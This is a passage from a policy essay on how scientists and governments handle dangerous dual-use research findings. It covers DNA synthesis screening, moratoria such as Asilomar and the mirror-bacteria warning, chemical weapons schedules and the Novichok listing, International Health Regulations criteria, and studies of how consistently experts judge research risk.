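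The repair has limits too. Most DNA screening was still voluntary and uneven in June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026). A customer can therefore look for a supplier with weaker checks. AI tools have also improved since 2023. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and chairs the consortium, would like someone to repeat the test every six months.

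The judgement was also not fully independent. The researchers chose and funded IBBIS, the organisation that now controls access to their data, and its technical lead was one of the paper's authors. They may have chosen well, but a scientist who suspects a mistake in the work must ask IBBIS for the data needed to check it.

### Agreeing not to do the work

Scientists can also warn one another in public and agree not to do an experiment. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the risk. The meeting shaped the guidelines that the National Institutes of Health issued in 1976. The discussion was mainly about accidents, and the organisers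 left biological weapons off the agenda.

A more recent warning concerned mirror-image bacteria, which nobody could yet make. Many of the molecules in living cells could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror-image bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that it would have few natural enemies, so it might spread uncontrollably. They thought making one was at least ten years away. They asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for attempts, unless new evidence showed that the danger was small.

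Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the 38, had been trying to build a mirror-image cell but gave the project up. This is evidence that scientists will sometimes judge against their own interests. But the decision was easier because nobody was close to success, and researchers could continue to make mirror-image molecules for use in medicines.

The group had no equivalent of the DNA companies that it could tell in confidence. The people who could reduce the danger were those who might one day do or fund the work, and they were scattered around the world. Publication was the practical way to reach them, and it let other scientists check the argument, which the group set out in a technical report of about 300 pages. Hostile readers could also learn from it that such a weapon might be possible, but that risk was easier to accept because making one was far beyond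 the ability of any small group.

Scientists discussed the warning at several meetings in 2025, including those at Asilomar in February for the anniversary, at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. The same year, the bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror-image cells. Researchers still disagreed about where to stop. Some steps towards a mirror-image cell would also help to produce useful drugs, and chemists in the field feared that restrictions would spread to harmless work. Neither the scientists nor the UNESCO committee can force a laboratory to observe a moratorium.

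### What journals catch

Most findings are never discussed at an international meeting. If nobody has raised a concern earlier, a journal's editors and reviewers are usually the last people who can. In 2003, a group of leading journals agreed to look out for papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit, and to change or reject them.

The National Academies found in 2017 that few papers had received a detailed security review, and that authors or journals had rarely restricted any information. In 2011, David Resnik and colleagues published a survey with responses from the editors of 155 biomedical journals. Fewer than one in ten journals had a written policy on dual-use research, and only about one in seventeen had dealt with such a paper in the previous five years.

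Dangerous papers may be rare, or editors may have missed some, since most had no policy that told them what to look for. A count of flagged papers doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. The National Academies added that journals had no shared policy and editors had no systematic way to ask US government experts for advice. An author can also post a paper online before any editor sees it.

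Peer review can work against caution, because reviewers ask for enough detail to repeat an experiment. *Science* and the protein researchers needed a new kind of arrangement to avoid this problem. The National Academies concluded that intervening early in a project is likely to work better than intervening at publication, when more people already know the result.

### Whether a researcher has a duty to report, and to whom

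If scientists are to judge findings, each of them needs to know what she owes to people outside her laboratory. The argument for a personal duty to report is that the virologist created the danger, though by accident, and may for now be the only person who can see it. Telling someone is also a small burden compared with the harm an epidemic could do. If a chemist found that his factory was leaking poison into a river, few people would think he could keep quiet just because no law required him to speak.

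The comparison is imperfect because the poison is already doing harm, whereas her finding harms nobody unless someone else misuses it. Telling the town about the leak doesn't increase the harm, but everyone who hears about her finding could reveal or use it. If she destroyed the virus and said nothing, she might do less harm than if she reported it to a careless official.

But silence is safe only while nobody else makes the discovery. A scientist's duty to warn someone grows stronger as a repeat discovery becomes more likely and as a warning becomes more useful to defenders. A duty to tell somebody who can help is therefore easier to defend than a duty to tell one fixed authority in every case.

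She must still choose the recipient, and expertise in viruses may not help her much. She knows what her altered virus does to a vaccine, but probably not which hostile groups want such a weapon or which laboratories leak. The National Academies reported that even experts hold "fundamentally divergent views" about the threat from biological weapons. She should therefore consult at least one person who understands security, as well as colleagues in her own field, before deciding to keep a finding to herself.

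Her own interests could also distort her judgement. She needs papers to advance her career, so she has a reason to decide that the result is harmless. Szilard saw this problem in 1940 and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications. Later proposals relied more on goodwill. Miller's *National Academy proposes scientists self-police* (2003) describes a plan for scientists to review all American biotechnology experiments that terrorists might exploit, with no penalty for refusing to cooperate. The committee behind the plan counted partly on scientists' wish to avoid stricter government rules, but that wish also gives them a reason to keep embarrassing cases quiet.

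Many researchers would never make a judgement at all. In 2017 the National Academies found that most life scientists had little awareness of biosecurity, and that courses rarely covered dual-use research unless students worked with listed pathogens. The scientists in the protein-design and mirror-image bacteria cases were unusually alert to misuse, and Horvitz had been looking for such a flaw when he found one. Their success is little evidence of how a researcher who has never considered misuse would act.

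Reporting is harder when the dangerous work is someone else's. A junior researcher who reports her supervisor may lose her job, and if she is wrong she may ruin his career. Michael Stebbins, a biologist, argued around 2008 in the Federation of American Scientists' *The "What if?" of Dual-Use Research Awareness* that a duty to report would make every working biologist a potential whistleblower. Yet he knew of no reliable independent system through which they could get advice or report a concern. American law protected some whistleblowers, but many scientists feared reprisals and some distrusted the police.

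Stebbins proposed an online advice service run by an organisation outside government. Its staff would pass each question to scientists, lawyers and ethicists without revealing who had asked it, and would help the researcher approach the police if someone was breaking the law. He admitted that the service could not promise complete anonymity, and he thought some people would almost certainly use it to hurt rivals. A service like this would also suit the virologist, who could ask for advice before deciding whether to make a formal report.

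No advice service would have helped much inside the Soviet biological weapons programme. Scientists there understood the danger of their findings better than anyone, but the state had recruited them to produce those findings and punished people who revealed secrets. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, told British officials about it only after he defected in 1989. Scientists' judgement can restrain secret weapons work when individuals refuse to join or speak out, but a government can still make a weapon if enough other scientists are willing to work on it.

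## How reportable findings can be defined in advance

Scientists who rely on their own judgement can decide case by case, but a law that requires them to report must define in advance which findings it covers, because a court could hardly punish them for breaking a rule they had no way of applying. Yet the most important finding may be one nobody foresaw. For example, a rule written the year before the Australian mousepox experiment would probably have listed smallpox but not mousepox.

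Lawmakers and their advisers have tried five kinds of trigger. A rule may name particular agents or chemicals, describe kinds of experiment, set a threshold for quantity or laboratory size, depend on how much harm something could do, or depend on what somebody intends to do with it. Most of the drafters had materials, laboratories or weapons in mind rather than findings.

### Lists of chemicals and how they change

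The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them, while Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that industry also needs. An entry may name one compound or a whole family. The advantage of a list is that chemists can check a compound against it and get a clear answer, which should be the same for each of them.

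But lists go out of date. The convention's schedules did not change from 1993 until 2019, and their most serious omission was the Novichoks, nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, explain that Western governments knew about these agents by the 1990s but did not try to have them listed because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and helping other countries make the agents.

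In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok in the English town of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent. That summer Dawn Sturgess died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same class of poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denies any part in the attack. On 16 October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). (The OPCW is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.)

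States can change the schedules without renegotiating the treaty. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of selected members, considers a proposal, and its recommendation becomes final unless a member objects within 90 days. The Council recommended the three countries' proposal in January 2019. It declined to recommend a separate Russian proposal because members disagreed about whether some of the chemicals met the convention's criteria for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the three countries' proposal, so both went to the annual meeting of all members. In September Russia dropped the disputed chemicals, and on 27 November the members adopted both proposals by consensus. It was the first change to the schedules in the convention's history, as the OPCW's director-general noted in a statement quoted in Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

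The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, nearly 20 months after the first proposal. The convention does not say when a state must declare a laboratory that is already working with a newly listed chemical, so the OPCW's staff had to work out the dates from other provisions. Under the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a state had until 2 October 2020, 31 months after the attack in Salisbury, to declare such a laboratory if the work was going to continue in 2021. Costanzi and Koblentz add that a state would not have to declare a laboratory it had already dismantled. A month after Britain accused it, Russia had announced that it would demolish the institute where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks were developed.

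The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) states that members updated the lists to address "existing risks and threats". But the update left gaps. One new entry covers a single compound and omits its close relatives. Costanzi and Koblentz urged members to list whole families of compounds so that nobody could avoid the rules by slightly altering a listed one.

A published list can also draw attention to dangerous chemicals, which was one of the reasons for leaving the Novichoks out in 1993. By 2019 that reason was much weaker, because a former Soviet chemist had described the agents in a book about ten years earlier. Updating a list can spread information too. The OPCW did not publish the details of Russia's proposal, but the US Department of Commerce published them to ask companies whether the change would hurt their business.

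Governments can safely list a danger once it is widely known, but a duty to report discoveries is most useful before then. They could keep the list secret, but then scientists would not know when they had found something on it.

### Kinds of experiment

A rule that describes experiments can cover an agent its drafters had never heard of. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, named seven "experiments of concern". Broadly, these would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to drugs, make it more harmful, help it spread, let it infect new species, help it escape detection, or turn an agent into a weapon. The committee wanted experts to discuss such experiments before scientists carried them out or published the details. The mousepox experiment fits the first category because it made a vaccine ineffective, even though no list of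 human diseases would have included the virus.

The US government then adopted a much narrower rule. According to the National Academies, its 2012 policy on dual use research of concern covered seven similar kinds of experiment, but only with 15 named agents and toxins. The work also had to fit the policy's general definition of such research. Mousepox virus was not among the 15, so the policy would have missed the mousepox result. Each added requirement exempts more harmless research, but it also makes the rule more likely to miss a dangerous finding.

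A scientist can apply a rule based on kinds of experiment early, because she knows what she plans to do. The 2012 policy required scientists to make the first assessment when they proposed a project. But the virologist's result was unexpected, so nothing in her proposal would have matched a category. Such a rule needs to apply again when the results arrive, as the US policy of July 2026 does.

### Quantities and the size of a laboratory

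Inspectors can check a number more easily than a description. The negotiators who tried to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention relied heavily on numbers and on features of buildings. On 30 March 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, proposed a 210-page compromise text (Rissanen, 2001, *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*).

*The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) sets out what a state would have had to declare each year: its biodefence programmes, its laboratories with the highest level of containment, certain production plants and specified work with listed agents. The state would have had to declare a laboratory one containment level lower only if the laboratory had more than 100 square metres of working space and had also made vaccines or certain other products, or genetically modified a listed agent. Pearson and colleagues approved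 of these limits because the limits excluded places of very little relevance. For example, a state would not have had to declare a biodefence programme that consisted of one person reading the scientific literature.

A limit on laboratory size is useful in a search for weapons programmes, which need room and equipment once they begin to produce anything, but it is much less useful for discoveries, because a team with 90 square metres can find the same thing as a team with 110. The Chemical Weapons Convention's exemption for small amounts has the same weakness. It covers laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year in total, for research or medicine, but a chemist can learn what a new compound does from far less.

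The draft also contained a list of agents, which shows how much bargaining such a list can involve. Negotiators disagreed over some entries, and the compromise text included one species of *Brucella*, a genus of bacteria that infects animals and people, but left out another. The text stated that unlisted agents could matter too, but one duty to declare work still applied only to listed agents.

The negotiations collapsed in 2001, when the US ambassador Donald Mahley rejected the text. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote his complaint about the "inherent difficulty of crafting a mechanism suitable" for the biological threat. They also quote the negotiators' instructions to seek measures that would apply to "all relevant facilities and activities" and be "as non-intrusive as possible". Those aims conflict because the same equipment can make weapons and vaccines, so a rule that covers every relevant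 laboratory will also cover many harmless ones.

### How much harm a finding could do

A consequence test classifies something by how much harm it could do, without needing to name it. The best-known example dates from 1948, when a UN commission on conventional armaments had to separate its work from the Atomic Energy Commission's. It defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, together with any future weapons that had "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or the others it had named.

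The definition's breadth makes it hard to apply because people can disagree about what counts as comparable, especially before anyone has built the weapon. The definition originally served only to divide work between two committees, so it did not need to settle that question. The difficulty became obvious in 1975, when the Soviet Union proposed a treaty to ban all new weapons of mass destruction. Western governments replied that a treaty must specify what it bans, and that they would rather negotiate about each new weapon once somebody had identified it. States never agreed on the general treaty, but the UN General Assembly still asks its disarmament negotiators in Geneva to keep the subject under review.

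A consequence test is even harder to apply to a finding than to a weapon. The virologist would have to estimate whether her virus could spread among people, whether a hostile group could make it from her description, and how quickly doctors could respond. Before the experiment she could only have guessed, so such a test usually becomes useful only once there is a result.

### What somebody intends to do

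The Chemical Weapons Convention combines its lists with a rule about purpose, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. Article II treats all toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the convention, such as medicine, farming or protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities must also fit the permitted purpose. This rule made it illegal to use a Novichok in Salisbury in 2018, two years before the new Novichok entries in the lists took effect.

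The rule can also trigger a report, because a state must declare any chemical weapons it has, whether or not the chemicals are on a list. It doesn't go out of date, and a would-be attacker can't learn from it which chemicals to study. But it applies only to people who have a forbidden purpose, and they are the least likely to report themselves. A researcher who makes a dangerous discovery by accident and means no harm has no duty under it to report.

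Inspectors, too, have to infer a state's intentions from what it makes, how much it makes and whether it told them. This is why the convention needs schedules to guide where inspectors spend their time, as well as a rule about purpose to define what is illegal.

### A short list and four questions

Countries already decide whether to notify WHO of an event using Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, whose criteria combine a list with a judgement about the event's consequences.

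The International Health Regulations at first required countries to report only the diseases on a list. The first version, from 1969, covered six diseases, and by 1981 only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained, according to the Pan American Health Organization's news release *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) broke out in southern China in late 2002, the regulations did not require China to report it, because the disease was new and so was not on the list. A revision adopted in 2005 extended the reporting duty to any event that might become an international emergency.

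Officials start with a list of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. They must notify WHO of even a single case. For any other event that might be of international concern, including one with an unknown cause, they answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
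- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* lists four questions for national officials to answer about a health event: whether its public health impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions. If they answer yes to at least two, they must notify WHO. If not, they do not notify WHO yet but must reassess the event when they learn more. Officials must always answer these questions for events involving certain diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola.

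In June 2024 member states kept the four diseases and the four questions but added a phrase about other events. Under the amended text, officials must apply the questions "in particular" to clusters of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, a description that fits the first known cases of COVID-19 well. The older wording already covered events of unknown cause, so the new phrase mainly clarifies what officials should watch for. The amended version took effect on 19 September 2025 and applies to 182 of the 196 countries that are parties, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*.

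Officials generally find Annex 2 helpful. For *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, Anema, Druyts and colleagues surveyed the national offices that deal with WHO. The survey ran from October 2009 to February 2010, and 133 of the 193 offices replied. About 95 per cent said Annex 2 was always or usually useful in deciding whether to notify. But 88 per cent called it fully relevant to smallpox, compared with 45 per cent for chemical contamination. In separate interviews, some officials said it was hard to apply to events such as chemical spills because experts had no agreed ranking of pathogens and toxins. Officials were judging a tool they are obliged to use, but their answers suggest that even general questions work best for the dangers their drafters knew well.

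The instrument's examples are surprisingly close to the virologist's case. They include vaccine failure as a sign of serious impact, and under them an event can be a significant risk even when there are few or no human cases. This lends some support to the argument that making her virus would itself be a reportable event, although the examples are not binding.

Lawmakers could write similar questions for findings, but they should not copy the rule that a yes to any two questions requires a report. Under Annex 2, a country must report an event that is unusual and likely to disrupt trade even if its effect on health is slight. One unnecessary notification does little harm. But nearly every result worth publishing is new, so if novelty were one of the questions, most research would need only one more yes to be reportable, even if it posed no danger. A better rule would require a yes to the question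 about serious harm and to at least one other.

### One finding and the five triggers

A case from 2022 shows how differently the triggers work. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, had invited researchers to a conference on the security risks of new technology (Hendrix, 2022, *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*). One of those invited was Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that uses artificial intelligence to look for medicines. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues there wondered whether someone could use their software to cause harm. They tried it, and in under six hours the software had proposed deadly molecules, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). The researchers did not make any of them.

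They published an account that March with co-authors from Spiez and King's College London. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) calls the paper a "wake-up call" for companies that use such software. They found that a common tool could be misused in this way, which matters more than any single molecule. The table shows how a duty to report based on each trigger would have applied to this finding.

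| Trigger | Text | At the proposal | At the result | At publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | Chemical Weapons Convention schedules | Misses it | Misses it, because nobody made a listed chemical | Misses it |
| Kind of experiment | Experiments of concern; 2012 US policy | Misses it | Misses it, because the work involved no pathogen or listed toxin | Misses it |
| Quantity or facility | Draft biological protocol of 2001 | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
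| Consequence | 1948 definition, reworded to cover findings | Catches it only if somebody foresees the result | Catches it if the person judging expects serious harm | Catches it on the same condition, but with little time left to act |
| Purpose | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article II | Misses it, because the aim was to warn | Misses it | Misses it |

The schedules apply to chemicals that people make, keep or trade, so a computer design does not count even if it matches an entry. The biological rules do not cover the work because it involved synthetic chemicals, and the 2001 draft does not cover it because it was done on a computer. Some rules for AI developers set thresholds for computing power, but a few hours' work at a small company probably would not have reached one. Annex 2 would not have applied either, because no event had put anyone's health at risk.

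Defining reportable findings by purpose gives the oddest result, because it treats the same findings differently depending on why they were sought. The convention forbids states to develop chemical weapons, so a government that ran the same software to find a new weapon would arguably have broken the convention before making anything. Urbina's team did the same work to warn people, which was lawful. A thief could have used either group's results.

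Only the consequence test could have applied to the finding, and people would have disagreed about whether it did. Chris von Csefalvay, a critic of the paper, called the danger an "unreasonable spectre" and said that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents (von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*). He has a point, because a design is only the start of making a weapon, and governments that want a nerve agent can choose a known one. But software that proposes unfamiliar poisons could help somebody avoid the lists. A scientist who agreed with von Csefalvay could have decided in good faith that she had nothing to report.

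Timing also matters. The proposal was for a conference talk, and few reviewers would have seen a danger in it. By publication, an authority could have done little except ask the journal to remove details. A report would have been most useful just after the result, when only a few people knew of it and they had not yet decided what to tell the conference.

Now that the case is known, lawmakers could add a category for work that uses software to look for more toxic chemicals. This would identify similar work at the proposal stage. They would have to word the category carefully, because drug companies routinely predict toxicity in order to avoid it. They would also be writing the rule after the first discovery, as states did with the Novichoks. In practice, an open question about harm is needed to identify the first case of a new danger, and a list or category can then identify later cases with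 less effort.

### Precision against coverage

The choice between triggers depends on how many harmless projects a country is willing to examine for each dangerous one it finds. Precision is the share of reported projects that are dangerous, and coverage is the share of dangerous projects that are reported.

Suppose that scientists in one country carry out 10,000 projects a year and that 10 of those projects produce a dangerous finding. These numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

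| Trigger | Projects reported | Dangerous findings among them | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 24 | 4 | 17 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Consequence test | 508 | 8 | 1.6 per cent | 80 per cent |

The consequence test finds four more dangerous results but requires 484 more reports, or 121 for each. If an expert takes two days to review each report, every additional dangerous finding requires 242 days of work. That is little work for a finding that could start an epidemic, but a lot for one that could poison a few people. Reviewers who read hundreds of harmless reports may also start to skim, and the office that collects the reports becomes a better target for spies.

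Local advisers could reduce the experts' workload by screening reports first, much as the Maryland group's plan for biology sent only the most dangerous projects to an international body. If advisers dismissed 450 of the 500 harmless reports and one of the 8 dangerous ones, the experts would receive 57 reports, including 7 of dangerous findings. That is slightly more than twice as many reports as under the list, and nearly twice as many dangerous findings. But if advisers were as likely to dismiss a dangerous report as a harmless one, on average fewer than one of the 8 dangerous findings would reach the experts.

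## How consistently people apply the definitions

A scientist has to decide whether her own result fits the definition before any adviser can screen a report. If two competent people can read the same definition and reach opposite answers, whether an authority hears of a finding will depend on who made it. The best evidence on how consistently people apply such definitions comes from officials who judged disease outbreaks and biologists who judged research projects.

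### Ten invented health events

*Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, 2011) gave short descriptions of ten fictitious events to the national offices that deal with WHO and asked whether they would report each one under Annex 2. Annex 2 normally makes an event reportable if it meets two of four criteria. Of the 193 offices, 142 (74 per cent) replied between November 2009 and January 2010. Seven public health experts judged the same events, and the researchers used the experts' answer as the standard whenever at least five of them agreed.

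For the typical event, 78 per cent of offices gave the same answer. They agreed well on the six events that most would have reported, with majorities of 76 to 91 per cent. On the other four they were close to evenly split, with 54 to 60 per cent choosing the most common answer.

The experts thought five of the events were reportable and four were not. They could not agree on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which people rarely catch. The typical office recognised four of the five reportable events (its sensitivity, or coverage) but correctly left out only two of the four others (its specificity). On average, an office matched the experts on 6.2 of these nine events, while an office that reported everything would have matched them on five.

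Officials agreed when common sense was enough, and hardly anyone disputed that heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water was serious. Officials disagreed on matters of degree, such as whether a moderate rise in dengue cases was serious, because Annex 2 sets no threshold for the number of cases. Most thought that a local outbreak of bacteria resistant to every drug was serious, so their decision depended on whether it was also unusual. Drug resistance is increasing, so an official could reasonably consider such an outbreak expected.

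About 64 per cent of offices also departed from the two-criteria rule at least once, which affected 15 per cent of all assessments. These departures made their answers more accurate. If they had followed the rule strictly, the typical office would have correctly left out only one of the four events instead of two, and would not have recognised significantly more of the reportable ones.

Ten short descriptions can't represent every kind of danger, and some officials may have felt that a needless report looked better than a missed one. Agreement with the experts was higher in offices that used Annex 2 more often, so practice may help. But frequency of use and national income together explained only 15 per cent of the variation between offices.

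### Real outbreaks judged with hindsight

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested Annex 2 on 175 real events involving new, returning or drug-resistant infections. One investigator applied the criteria strictly, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, who did not know the investigator's answers, then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

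The investigator would have reported 44 of the 46 events the experts picked out, but also 80 of the other 129, so just over a third of the reports would have been right. Because one person applied the criteria, these results are evidence about the rule's accuracy, not about whether different people would apply it the same way.

The investigator's answers matched the experts' judgements in hindsight 96 per cent of the time on travel and trade restrictions and 81 per cent of the time on international spread. They matched only 58 per cent of the time on whether an event was unusual and 50 per cent on whether it was serious. The low agreement on seriousness is discouraging for a duty to report discoveries, which would depend mainly on a question about serious harm. The two criteria with high agreement concern things that people can observe, such as cases abroad or a closed border, while a result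 in the virologist's notebook gives them nothing similar to observe.

The effects of an outbreak usually become clear within months, so officials can learn from their mistakes. A dangerous discovery may go unused for decades, and even then nobody can be sure it was harmless. Officials also lose little by reporting too much, while a scientist may report too little if a report could stop her project. As with outbreaks, people probably agree about extreme cases and disagree about matters of degree.

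### Experts who rated the same research

Evidence closer to the virologist's case comes from iGEM, a yearly competition in which student teams engineer living things. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) recruited 18 experienced reviewers and 49 recent competitors in 2021 to assess up to four past projects each. One team had used insects to carry a protective virus to crops. Another had expanded the range of building blocks for making proteins. A third had made a fungus better at killing cockroaches, and the fourth had engineered bacteria to produce psilocybin, a drug that is illegal in many countries but may help treat mental illness.

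The participants read four to eight pages about each project and answered questions adapted from the US government's guide to dual use research of concern. They then rated the risk from 1 to 5 and said which of eight measures they would recommend, from more training to stopping the project.

Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project. On two of the projects, their ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Two experts chosen at random agreed on about 60 per cent of the measures. The experts mostly agreed that the team did not need to change or stop its project. On the six milder measures, two experts agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses.

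The experts' ratings varied as much as the students'. Their estimates of how much current synthetic biology research could be of concern under the US definition ranged from 3 to 100 per cent, with an average of 46. On average, the participants rated the cockroach project the least risky of the four, although iGEM's organisers had considered it a near miss and tightened their rules afterwards.

When experts disagree like this, a committee's decision can depend on who sits on it. Two of the eight experts who made recommendations on the insect project wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all experts share that view, the chance that a committee of five contains none of them is 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent. One in eight wanted to stop the psilocybin project. If that proportion holds for all experts, the chance that a committee of five contains none of them is about 51 per cent. These estimates are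 rough because they are based on so few experts, but they suggest that two universities could treat the same project differently by luck.

Greene and colleagues suggest several explanations but did not test them. Some participants may not have counted illegal drug production as a dual-use danger, which a clearer definition would settle. Several complained that they had too little information. Reviewers also differ in what they know about who might misuse research and in how much risk they will accept, and no definition can change that. Their enthusiasm for a project and familiarity with its topic were not significantly related to their risk ratings. Working through the government's questions did not change the students' ratings on average, so a longer form may not help much.

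The study probably overstates how much reviewers usually disagree, because the researchers chose projects that were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous, and the experts worked alone and could not question the teams. Disagreement is also common in other kinds of review. In *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials*, two assessors used the same checklist to judge whether medical trials were trustworthy and gave different overall ratings to 63 of 206 trials. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, pairs of human reviewers for a cardiology journal agreed on what to recommend in 80 per cent of comparisons.

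### Why reviewers have flagged so little

The experts estimated, on average, that nearly half of synthetic biology could be of concern. If so, journals and funders should come across such work constantly, but they have flagged very little. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collects these figures.

| Who reviewed the work | What they reviewed | Number flagged | Rate |
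|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | 1 in 5,300 |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | 1 in 2,600 |
| NIH, work it funded elsewhere, 2012 | 381 projects with high-consequence pathogens or toxins | 10 | 1 in 38 |
| NIH, work in its own laboratories, 2012 | 404 projects with high-consequence pathogens or toxins | 0 | None |

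Nature Publishing Group flagged 28 papers and rejected none of them for being too dangerous. The journals' counts are not quite comparable to NIH's, because a journal may flag a paper just to get a second opinion.

Reviews may identify few dangerous findings because such findings are rare, but Rappert thinks the way people carry out reviews also reduces the number. Most systems depend on scientists to flag their own work, and many scientists know little about misuse. Reviewers usually consider one experiment at a time. Since each experiment adds only a little to what is already known, they can nearly always say that the danger existed before. They also tend to assume benefits but require evidence of risks, which they have no agreed method for estimating. Few organisations publish their review outcomes, so reviewers can't easily learn from one another.

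Scientists may also deal with some dangers before a formal review. In a 2007 survey of American life scientists, nearly one in six said they had changed their research because they feared it might help bioterrorists. Only 16 per cent of those invited completed the survey, and worried scientists were probably more likely to answer. The survey still suggests that some of the missing cases never reached a reviewer because a scientist had already dropped the experiment or left something out of the paper.

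The NIH figures are the hardest to explain by rarity alone. If reviewers had picked ten of the 785 projects at random, the chance that all ten would be outside NIH's own laboratories would have been less than one in a thousand. Either the two groups of scientists did different kinds of work with these pathogens or their reviewers applied the definition differently, but the totals don't show which.

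### Rare findings among many papers

When few discoveries are dangerous, even good reviewers' reports will often be wrong. In Edelstein and colleagues' test, as many as a third of the reports were right because about a quarter of the outbreaks were of international concern. A much smaller share of research papers would be dangerous.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 papers in 100,000 are dangerous, and that a screen catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The screen produces 8 true reports and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one report in a hundred concerns a real danger. The table shows the results if a second group of reviewers then examines every flagged paper. The fractions are averages over many such sets of papers.

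| Arrangement | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are true | Dangerous papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8 per cent | 2 |
| Second review as accurate as the first, with independent errors | 6.4 | 10 | 39 per cent | 3.6 |
| Second review that keeps 90 per cent of true reports and 10 per cent of false ones | 7.2 | 100 | 7 per cent | 2.8 |

The second row is probably too optimistic. A harmless paper that looked dangerous to the first reviewer may well look dangerous to the second, so the second review would remove fewer false reports than it would if the reviewers' errors were independent. In both cases, the second review makes the reports much more useful but loses some of the dangerous papers that the first screen caught. If an expert spends two days on each of the 1,008 flagged papers, the second review also takes 2,016 working days, or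 about a year's work for nine people.

An authority that cared most about catching every dangerous paper could instead have two people screen each paper independently and accept a report from either. That would catch 9.6 of the 10 dangerous papers on average but double the false reports to about 2,000.

Software can do the first screening cheaply. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, screened about 52,000 biology preprints on the bioRxiv server for dual use research of concern. But it is hard to wrongly flag only 1 per cent of papers. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes tests of language models on a task that is probably easier, choosing papers for a literature review. In one test, GPT-4 kept 76 per cent of the relevant papers and rejected 91 per cent of the irrelevant ones. If the screen in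 the example wrongly flagged the other 9 per cent, it would produce about 9,000 false reports. Newer models may do better.

WHO can tolerate a high share of false alarms because countries send it few reports. By December 2011, more than four years after the regulations took effect, only 24 events reported by the United States had appeared on WHO's secure website, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. Edelstein and colleagues warned that the instrument's low specificity could become a problem if countries began reporting much more.

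### How much agreement a duty needs

A penalty is fair only if a scientist can predict how a court or funding agency would read the rule. The highest agreement Haustein and colleagues found on whether to report an event was 91 per cent. If scientists agreed that well about a reportable finding, 9 per cent of them would still break the rule in good faith. If a finding divided them as much as the dengue cases divided the health officials, more than 40 per cent might do so. A law that punished wrong judgements would therefore be fair only if perhaps 95 per cent or more of competent people gave the same answer. General questions about harm have produced far less agreement than that on difficult cases.

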